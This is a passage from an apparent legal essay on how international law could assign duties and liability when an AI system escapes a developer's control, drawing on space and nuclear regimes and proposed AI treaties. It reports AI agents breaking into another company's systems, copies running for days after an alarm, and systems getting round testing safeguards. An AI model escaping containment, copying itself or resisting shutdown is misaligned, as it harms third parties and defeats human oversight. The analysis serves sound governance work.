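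Sayapin considers a harder kind of case, pointing out that trading algorithms have crashed markets within minutes although nobody intended it and no central authority made the decision. If AI systems from nine countries interacted in a similar way and shut down State B's power grid, missing evidence might not be the only problem, because all nine governments might have supervised their developers carefully.

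### Rules about acts, risks from systems

Sayapin thinks international law "regulates the wrong object", because technological harm comes from interactions among software, data and infrastructure that no single actor controls. He also argues that legal responsibility comes too late, because the damage may have spread before anyone works out who caused it.

He is right about rules that apply only after someone has traced the harmful act. But State B can complain about State A's failure to supervise without tracing an AI system's behaviour to one person's decision.

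Sayapin wants to turn due diligence into "a duty of organised vigilance rather than episodic compliance". This would mean compulsory risk assessments for high-impact AI systems and enforceable resilience standards for critical digital infrastructure. Part of this has precedents. The Commission already expects governments to keep up with scientific developments when they regulate hazardous activities, and human rights law requires them to keep assessing dangers to life.

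The resilience standards would also impose duties on State B. If its government had let hospitals run for years without backups, State A could argue that State B had contributed to its own losses. Under the general rules on state responsibility, such a contribution can reduce compensation.

Two of Sayapin's proposals would change the law more. He wants joint oversight and information exchange to be legal obligations, and he thinks some technologies need collective limits that do not depend on each state's consent. Existing law has no general rule of either kind for AI.

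His point about timing is stronger if Coco and Dias are right about when a breach occurs. They write that a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* duty only when an act contrary to another state's rights takes place, and breaches the no-harm rule only after the damage has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. On this view, State B could not accuse State A of a breach merely for allowing a reckless test, and if the test caused human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim.

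The river cases and the 2025 climate opinion, which came after the chapter was written, support a more useful rule, under which a state can be in breach without proof of significant harm. If the same reasoning applies to AI, State B could object while a test is still running.

A claim based on the right to life might fail if the danger seemed remote. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a claim that rising seas would make islands in the Torres Strait uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. Nobody can give a similar timeframe for losing control of an AI system, so a court that waits for the danger to become clearer might act too late.

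### Which objections defeat coverage

An objection shows a gap in existing law only if it means that State A would owe nothing even if its supervision was extremely careless. The objection that the no-harm rule covers only physical activities could show such a gap. If the rule is limited in this way, and *Corfu Channel* applies only once a government knows about the escape, no general rule would require State A to supervise the test. State B would have to rely on human rights law, which rarely protects people abroad.

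The uncertain status of the precautionary principle defeats the broadest argument for a duty, but not the argument based on preventing harm. Whether State A broke its duty can depend on foreseeability and reasonable care, and whether it has to pay can depend on causation, but disputes about these questions do not show that the duty is absent. Late remedies also weaken the duty's enforcement without disproving its existence, although a duty that nobody can enforce beforehand may be worth very little when the catastrophe is irreversible.

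Even if State B wins all these arguments, it recovers nothing when State A has been careful. The hospitals and the port would then have to bear their own losses or try to recover them from the developer.

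## How earlier regimes made someone pay without proof of fault

For a few dangerous but lawful activities, governments have agreed on strict liability, meaning someone must pay compensation even if nobody was careless or broke the law. Under such a rule, State B would only have to prove that the escaped system caused its losses. The main examples are spaceflight, where a state pays for damage a spacecraft causes on the ground, and nuclear power, where the operator of a reactor pays first for an accident.

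### Satellites and private rockets

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made states liable for damage by objects launched from their territory, without expressly requiring fault or even a wrongful act (*Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry). The Space Liability Convention of 1972 set more detailed rules. Its text, published by the United Nations as *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, while liability for damage in orbit depends on fault.

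A launching state includes any state "from whose territory or facility a space object is launched". If a private company's rocket takes off from State A and falls on a town in State B, State A must pay, even if no official was involved in the launch. State B does not need to show that the company's conduct is attributable to State A.

This gives governments a reason to supervise private launches. American law, for example, requires a company to obtain a licence and to carry up to $500 million of insurance per launch against third-party claims.

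An injured state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, and its citizens do not first have to sue in the launching state's courts. If a year of negotiations fails, either state can demand a three-member claims commission. If the other state refuses to appoint its member, the chairman can decide alone. Such a case is easier to start than one at the International Court of Justice, but the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to make it binding.

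### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada. Its debris scattered radioactivity over 124,000 square kilometres, according to the Canadian government's page *COSMOS 954*. The debris killed nobody, but some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) puts the cost of the search and clean-up at almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 and accepted C$3 million in April 1981.

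*After the Fall*, an article in a McGill University law journal, explains that Canada claimed much less than the cost because it left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. Canada also did not ask for interest.

Most of the debris fell on wilderness, so Canada had to explain what the satellite had damaged. It argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was "damage to property" under the Convention. State B could make a similar argument about unusable hospital computers, though the port's lost business would be harder to fit into that definition.

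Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for high-risk activities. Such a principle might cover advanced AI without a new treaty, but the settlement is poor evidence that it exists. The protocol mentions neither the Convention nor any legal duty to pay, and *After the Fall* notes that it does not expressly acknowledge liability.

The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was about to come down, and took months to answer urgent questions about the reactor. Canada complained about this as well as about money. In 2026, Australia complained about a similar silence from OpenAI.

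### Nuclear power stations

The two main treaties on nuclear accidents are the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly Western European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all countries. Both make the operator of the power station alone liable to victims, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, and victims do not have to prove that anybody was at fault. They normally sue in the country where the accident happened, and the other parties to the treaty must enforce the judgment.

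In return, the treaties allow limits on how much the operator pays and how long victims have to file a claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) traces this bargain to the United States in the 1950s, when companies and insurers would not accept unlimited risk from reactors. In 1957 Congress responded with a law that combined private insurance with a government guarantee. The limits on liability were therefore meant to get an industry started as well as to protect victims.

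The Paris system now has three layers of compensation. The operator's insurance or other financial security must cover at least €700 million, the operator's home state adds €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. During the drafting, Germany and Austria objected that channelling liability to the operator put efficiency ahead of justice, since a negligent supplier might pay nothing.

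Time limits have been another weakness, because cancer can appear decades after exposure to radiation. Revisions to both treaties extended the period for claims over death and injury from ten years to thirty, according to *Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2006). The article also criticises how little the treaties provide for irreparable environmental damage.

### Why the Soviet Union paid nothing abroad for Chernobyl

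In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Radioactive rain fell across much of Europe, and governments as far away as Britain restricted sales of meat or vegetables and compensated their own farmers. The Soviet Union had paid Canada for a fallen satellite five years earlier, but it paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl.

The main legal reason was that the Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2005) reported that Russia's parliament ratified the Vienna Convention only in 2005. Without a treaty, other governments would have had to rely on the general duty to prevent harm and show that the Soviet authorities had failed to take proper care. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, published within weeks of the accident, reported that lawyers had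 considered *Trail Smelter*, *Corfu Channel* and Cosmos 954 as precedents but thought each differed from Chernobyl in crucial ways.

Governments also had political reasons not to claim. Several reserved the right to do so, but none did. Many of them had reactors of their own and might have had to pay under the same precedent.

Even the Vienna Convention would not have helped much, because it allowed a state to limit the operator's liability to $5 million at the 1963 value of gold, or roughly $50 million at 1986 prices. In 1997, governments raised the lowest limit a state could set and agreed on a separate Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage to make more money available.

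Chernobyl is a reason to doubt that strict liability for AI will develop without a treaty. State B would be in the same position as the Soviet Union's neighbours, exposed to a dangerous activity in another state with no agreement that made anyone pay for the damage.

### The Commission's 2006 principles

The International Law Commission tried to fill this gap for hazardous activities in general. Its 2006 draft principles on the allocation of loss supplement its 2001 articles on prevention by addressing harm that still occurs. Under them, each state should ensure that foreign victims of hazardous activities on its territory receive "prompt and adequate compensation". It should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available. It should also give foreign victims the same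 access to its courts as its own citizens.

The principles do not require the state itself to pay the victims, so they are closer to the nuclear conventions than to the space treaty. They are also not binding. The Commission wrote "should" in nearly all of them, which would have been an odd choice if strict liability had already been general law, as Canada claimed in 1979.

Under the principles, the operator is whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. A developer whose system escapes should meet this definition, because the hazardous activity is the training or testing, which the developer controlled when the system got out. This should hold even if, as the developer might argue, nobody is in control after the escape. The developer has a better objection, which is that the commentary carries over the requirement that the harm result from an activity's physical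 consequences. As with the 2001 articles, that may exclude damage done through software.

### How AI differs from satellites and reactors

The space and nuclear treaties work as well as they do partly because of the things they regulate.

| | Space objects | Nuclear power | Escaped AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a government register? | Each launch | Each reactor | Data centres and large training runs, but not unauthorised copies |
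| Who pays? | The launching state | The operator, then public funds | No international rule; the developer is the obvious candidate |
| How can a victim trace the damage? | Debris and tracking data | Radiation, though the cause of a later cancer is hard to prove | Computer logs, if someone has kept them |
| How much money is available? | No fixed limit | Fixed minimum sums, often with a cap | Whatever the developer and its insurers can pay |

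Some form of registration is feasible for AI. The EU already requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A register could show that a developer in State A had built the system, even if nobody knew how many copies existed. The register would be less useful for models whose developers let anyone download and modify them.

That also makes it harder to decide who should pay. A reactor has one operator, usually a large company, but a small firm in a poor country may adapt an American AI model and sell it to hospitals. Tran doubts such firms could bear the cost and thinks choosing one responsible party might not be feasible in practice. In the running example the choice is easy, because the system escaped from its developer before anyone else had used it.

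The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes and would exempt businesses that only use or host the models. This resembles nuclear channelling, but the bill has no liability cap or compulsory insurance, and victims could still sue the exempt businesses under other laws.

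State B's hospitals might get nothing from the bill. It covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens 500, destroys more than $1 billion of property or disrupts critical infrastructure. The bill defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States or to the American state that passes the bill, so a lockout abroad that killed several patients would probably not qualify.

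Tracing the damage to the Soviet Union was fairly easy after Cosmos 954 came down. The Soviet Union had announced the launch, one fragment carried Cyrillic letters, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. By contrast, Porcaro (2026) reports in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible for the break-in. Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require technical means of tracing AI agents before a serious accident forces courts to improvise. A treaty could also copy the space convention's time limit. Under that rule, a victim that could not identify the launching state has a year to bring a claim from the date it learns, or should have learned, which state it was.

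The amount of money available is a more serious difficulty. The three layers of the Paris system total €1.5 billion, only a little more than the $1.4 billion threshold Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. Nuclear accidents can also cost far more. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ten trillion yen, and because Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability, the government had to keep the company solvent.

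Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability leaves the people it is meant to protect worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth. I find this more persuasive for a developer's customers than for a hospital in State B that never bought anything from the developer.

### Compensation schemes for AI

Tran wants any system for AI to have several layers, combining strict liability, pooled funds and international risk-sharing. The paper outlines these elements but deliberately proposes no particular institution, because Tran thinks agreement is unlikely while the United States and China are competing over AI.

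One of Tran's models is the no-fault scheme for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines that international bodies supplied to poorer countries. Victims did not have to sue a foreign manufacturer and could get compensation even if their country's courts were weak. A similar scheme would suit patients in State B, but Tran points out that vaccines protected the public, whereas AI companies mostly work for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses, developers would keep the gains and have less reason to be careful. A fund financed by developers according to the risks they create would avoid part of this problem.

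Without a treaty, victims depend on national law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to hold companies responsible for what their systems do. Weil had presented a framework at Harvard that February, consisting of strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure (Harvard, 2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such reforms would help State B's hospitals only if the hospitals could sue in American courts or enforce a judgment from their own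 courts against the developer's assets.

### Harm too large to compensate

Compensation requires a survivor to receive it and someone with enough money to pay it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". His examples include human extinction, a disaster that leaves no working courts, and an accident that kills a million people, which no company or insurer could pay for.

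Strict liability can still make a developer more careful before an accident, but the deterrent stops growing once the damages exceed what the company owns. If a $100 billion judgment would bankrupt it, the company has no additional financial reason to avoid an accident ten times worse. Making the host state liable, as the space treaty does, would raise that limit because a government can usually pay more than a company. A government can also order a test to stop.

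Weil's punitive damages are meant to deal with the same problem. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add a sum for the much larger risk the developer had taken. Developers who expected this would have a reason to reduce that risk. But many countries' courts do not award punitive damages, and the space treaty provides only for restoring victims to their earlier position. The method also works only if a smaller accident comes first, so a developer whose first serious failure was irreversible would never have to pay.

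## Proposals for a new legal category or treaty

Because some harm is too large to compensate, most proposals for new law deal with what states would have to do before it occurs. These duties matter more to State B than the bodies the proposals would create, such as an inspectorate or an international laboratory, because inspectors can only check whether State A has kept a promise it made. People often describe the proposals by these bodies, however.

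### A framework convention

In a framework convention, states recognise a problem, accept broad duties and agree to keep meeting, but leave the details to later agreements called protocols. The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required states to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the ozone layer, but not to cut production of any specific chemical. The Montreal Protocol added those cuts two years later.

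A similar convention on AI might name loss of control as a risk and require each party to supervise the developers on its territory and report serious incidents. These duties would apply as soon as the risk existed, so State B could allege a breach without waiting for damage. State A would be in breach if it had no rules for developers. If its rules were weak, State B would probably need a protocol that defined adequate rules before it could show a breach.

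The drafters could also leave loss of control undefined. Governments that disagree about whether it has to be permanent could then sign the same AI convention, but a court might have little guidance on what the term means for many years. The UN climate convention of 1992 aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define the word, and its parties did not write a temperature limit into a treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015.

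*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a less open-ended proposal, a framework convention that Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues put forward in 2024. The convention would set two risk thresholds. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only a joint international laboratory could develop a model. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop one until there were adequate ways of keeping it safe and under control. Both thresholds are qualitative, so the parties would still have to agree on who decides when a model has crossed one.

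### Computing power as a trigger

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A treaty can set a FLOP threshold and impose duties on any state where a developer exceeds it. As a trigger, this threshold has a practical advantage over risk or damage, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so a government can find out about them before the model exists.

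Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger, so Scholefield and colleagues treat the threshold as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. The thresholds in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

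Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and how they run their organisations. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. State A would breach such a treaty if it let the developer skip the audits or ignore a pause, even if no system had escaped. If the developer passed every audit and its system still escaped, State A would probably have complied with the treaty.

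The treaty would not need a definition of loss of control, since the auditors would decide which risks were unacceptable. But their tests are still immature. The UK AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that cannot do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that being able to do it does not necessarily make a model dangerous in practice. Others would avoid the problem by making developers produce positive evidence of safety. States could agree to this in a treaty even though general international law does not reverse the burden of proof.

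For the Hugging Face case, the audit of the organisation might have been the most useful of the three. An auditor who examined only the model would not have discovered that staff had let the test continue after an alert.

### A full draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of building AI far smarter than people. Article I of their draft bars states from developing or deploying superintelligence and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. States also may not permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and they must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures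 to stop countries outside the treaty from doing these things.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A court could hardly use this definition on its own, because nobody could safely prove that a system met it. Scher and colleagues therefore require the parties to presume that any developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

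The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of a model that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training an equivalent model from scratch in the same way.

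Scher and colleagues point out that the ban on blinding laser weapons covers weapons specifically designed to blind people and does not try to stop anyone from making one by accident. They want their treaty to prevent accidents too, so a breach depends on what a developer trains rather than on the developer's purpose, which is the test under the biological and chemical weapons treaties.

However, the limits on training would do little to help State B if the escaped system was an older model. The draft tries to preserve access to existing AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that controls on running trained models would have to be more invasive. A careless test of a model trained before the treaty could shut down State B's hospitals without breaching any limit on training.

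### Red lines and the end-2026 deadline

A third type of agreement would prohibit particular uses or behaviours of AI, whatever the computing power involved. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society organise the call, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

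The organisers do not endorse any specific red line, but they give examples. One would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of them. States would have to write these bans into national law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An independent body would oversee the treaty.

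The termination principle comes closest to making loss of control itself the trigger, but it is harder to apply than it looks. OpenAI found the last running copy of its research models ten days after its alarm went off in July 2026. State B could argue that OpenAI had therefore developed a system that people could not shut down immediately. OpenAI could reply that every copy stopped as soon as someone found it, so the models were easy to switch off and only the search was slow. The drafters would have to decide whether the rule is about the model or about the organisation that runs it.

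By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there was no sign of an agreement on red lines. The organisers' suggestions for meeting the deadline were more modest than the call itself. They hoped that by the end of the year a General Assembly resolution might welcome the red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing ministers might launch the negotiations. A binding treaty would have come later. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published by CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect on 24 September, recalled the deadline and urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now". It also asked for limits on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, because companies currently set and judge their own limits.

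Governments showed more interest in the last months of the year. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. A few days later, the organisers of the red lines campaign put the number of leaders at more than 27 heads of state and government. In a joint declaration on AI safety and security in November, leaders acknowledged a "common responsibility" for building safe AI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). On 1 December, BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety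 pact after Anthropic warning* reported that EU ministers wanted a global pact.

None of these statements creates a legal duty. According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries in late November for a global framework on AI risks within a year. The Stack, a technology news site, reported signs that UN leaders would push for a meeting in May 2027 to start considering a treaty.

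### A general law of catastrophic risk

The last type of proposal would cover AI together with other hazards that could kill huge numbers of people, such as engineered pandemics. In 2013, the American lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a treaty on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, including AI, nanotechnology and bioengineering. States would have much the same duty for each technology, and would have to assess the danger and take precautions before the danger was certain.

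The possible result would trigger such a law, so nobody would have to define loss of control. If an AI system helped release a pathogen, the law would apply whether a terrorist had directed the system, it had malfunctioned or it had escaped. A 2022 American law takes this approach domestically. It requires federal assessments of global catastrophic risk, including accidents with emerging technologies, and defines that risk by potential harm to human civilisation.

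States may soon conclude a treaty with some of these features. In 2016 the International Law Commission finished draft articles on protecting people in disasters. The draft defines a disaster as "a calamitous event or series of events" that causes, for example, widespread loss of life or large-scale damage and seriously disrupts society. Article 9 requires each state to reduce the risk of disasters, including through legislation, risk assessments and early warning systems. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to turn the draft into a binding treaty by the end of 2027.

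Bounded loss of control could meet that definition, and strict loss of control certainly would, but a few deaths in State B's hospitals might not. Most of the draft is about relief for people in the affected state, so State A could argue that Article 9 was not meant to govern how it supervises laboratories to protect foreigners. Negotiators who wanted the treaty to cover AI accidents could say so in the text.

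The breadth of a general law is also its main weakness. Governments watch for asteroids with telescopes and inspect biological laboratories for leaks, but neither practice helps them work out how to close off a test environment for an AI agent. A duty that covers all these hazards would have to be very general, and might add little to the existing duty to prevent harm beyond making clear that the existing duty covers software.

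### The duties compared

The answers for the framework convention and the general law depend heavily on drafting, so the table gives the most likely version.

| | Who owes the duty? | To whom? | What triggers it? | Who may complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Every party | The other parties | The recognised risk, with precise triggers in later protocols | Other parties, mainly through negotiation |
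| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Parties whose developers exceed the threshold | The other parties | Training above a set amount of computation; a finding of unacceptable risk, for the duty to pause | The network of safety institutes could order a pause |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Every party | The other parties | Training above the limits; restricted research; other steps towards superintelligence | Parties, through a dispute process; the United States and China would approve challenge inspections |
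| Red lines | Every party, which must pass the bans on to companies | Not specified, presumably the other parties | A prohibited use or behaviour | Not specified, but an independent body would oversee compliance |
| General law of catastrophic risk | Every party | The other parties, or all states | A credible risk of catastrophe from any covered hazard | Any party, if the duty protects a collective interest |

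None of these proposals depends on attributing the system's conduct to a state, and most would let another state object before anyone was hurt. They differ more in how easily State B could prove a breach. State B could prove a count of operations far more easily than an "unacceptable" risk, but the count is a less direct measure of what State B is worried about.

### States that do not consent

The United States may well refuse to join any such treaty, since it has opposed even modest steps. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. The American delegation objected that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime", although it mainly provided for discussions. The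 United States and China also cannot easily be treated as one bloc, since Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as moving apart.

The red lines organisers reply that smaller countries can make treaties without the largest powers. They cite the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Landmines are a fair example, because a country that clears its own mines protects its own people even if Russia keeps its stocks. The nuclear ban is less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same gap, because most of the leading developers would be outside it. Its members could still make access to their markets conditional on safe testing, within the limits of trade law.

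Scher and colleagues think a halt would need both the United States and China from the start. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft gives each country a seat and a veto on an executive council, and they expect most other countries to follow. They admit the political will does not exist yet and suggest starting with confidence-building measures.

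The draft treaty also addresses countries that refuse to join. Parties would deny them advanced AI chips, impose sanctions and, if necessary, use other means to disrupt their work on superintelligence. Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful. But two countries cannot give each other permission to break into a third country's data centres, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. The parties would need another legal basis for that kind of coercion, such as authorisation from the Security Council.

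### Definitions that go out of date

A treaty's technical definitions may be out of date by the time governments ratify it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train a model with that ability without any monitoring. This is partly why Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research into better training methods.

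Definitions based on ability can become outdated just as quickly. A ban on systems that can copy themselves may have covered only future systems when the drafters proposed it, but an agent that can rent a server and transfer files arguably has that ability already.

Treaties can allow for this. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by qualified majority to tighten the cuts for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without a new ratification. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions ranging from a yearly meeting in Geneva to revisions every couple of months. But the more often a technical body can change the threshold, the less a government knows when it signs about what it is agreeing to. Governments that already distrust international control of AI would find that hard to accept. A framework convention avoids the problem by containing few technical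 terms, though the problem would arise later in its protocols.

### Could a new treaty weaken the old duty?

Suppose governments adopt a treaty on AI containment and State A does not join. An AI system in State A then escapes, and State B relies on the customary duty to prevent harm. State A replies that governments would not have needed a treaty if that duty already covered AI.

When Nauru, Tuvalu and other small island states joined the UN climate convention in 1992, they declared that they were not giving up any rights under the general law of state responsibility. In 2025 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that the climate treaties had displaced the customary duty to prevent harm. An AI treaty could include a clause stating that it does not displace existing customary law, as the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention do.

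Such a clause protects the old duty only if the negotiations succeed. If diplomats proposed a duty to contain AI systems and powerful governments had it removed, State A could cite the deletion as evidence that states do not accept any such duty. This can easily happen. During the talks on autonomous weapons, the word "prohibitions" disappeared from a draft in the middle of the night. State B would then have to argue that governments often reject a treaty clause because they dislike its inspections or deadlines.

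### An advisory opinion or an agreed interpretation

Governments could instead seek an advisory opinion on what existing law requires, as they did on climate change. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether a state's duty to prevent significant harm applies to AI systems that private companies train and test on its territory, and what the state must do before a test and after a system escapes. The Court would not need a definition of superintelligence. The request would also not imply that no law applies, because the Court would be interpreting existing law.

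The proceedings would be useful whatever the Court decided. In their written statements, many governments would have to take a position on whether the law already requires them to control privately built AI. Those statements could later serve as evidence of customary law.

The Court might also give an unhelpful answer. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. If the Court held that the duty to prevent harm covers only environmental damage, State B would be worse off than it is now, when it can argue that the duty is broader. An opinion also takes time. The Assembly waited 28 months for the climate opinion it requested in March 2023.

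An agreed interpretation could be quicker than a new treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly ban the use of biological weapons, but in 1996 its parties declared, without amending it, that it effectively does. For customary law, governments could adopt a UN General Assembly declaration that the duty to prevent harm covers AI. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice treated states' support for a 1970 General Assembly declaration as evidence that they accepted the ban on force as law. A declaration on AI would have similar weight only if it described a legal duty and the main host states supported it.

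If that is too much to ask, governments could begin with the least burdensome part of the duty, which is to warn other states. The United States and China already plan to warn each other about serious AI incidents. A declaration could recognise that every state must promptly warn another country when it knows an escaped system has entered that country's computers. For this to work, host states would also have to make developers report such incidents to them.
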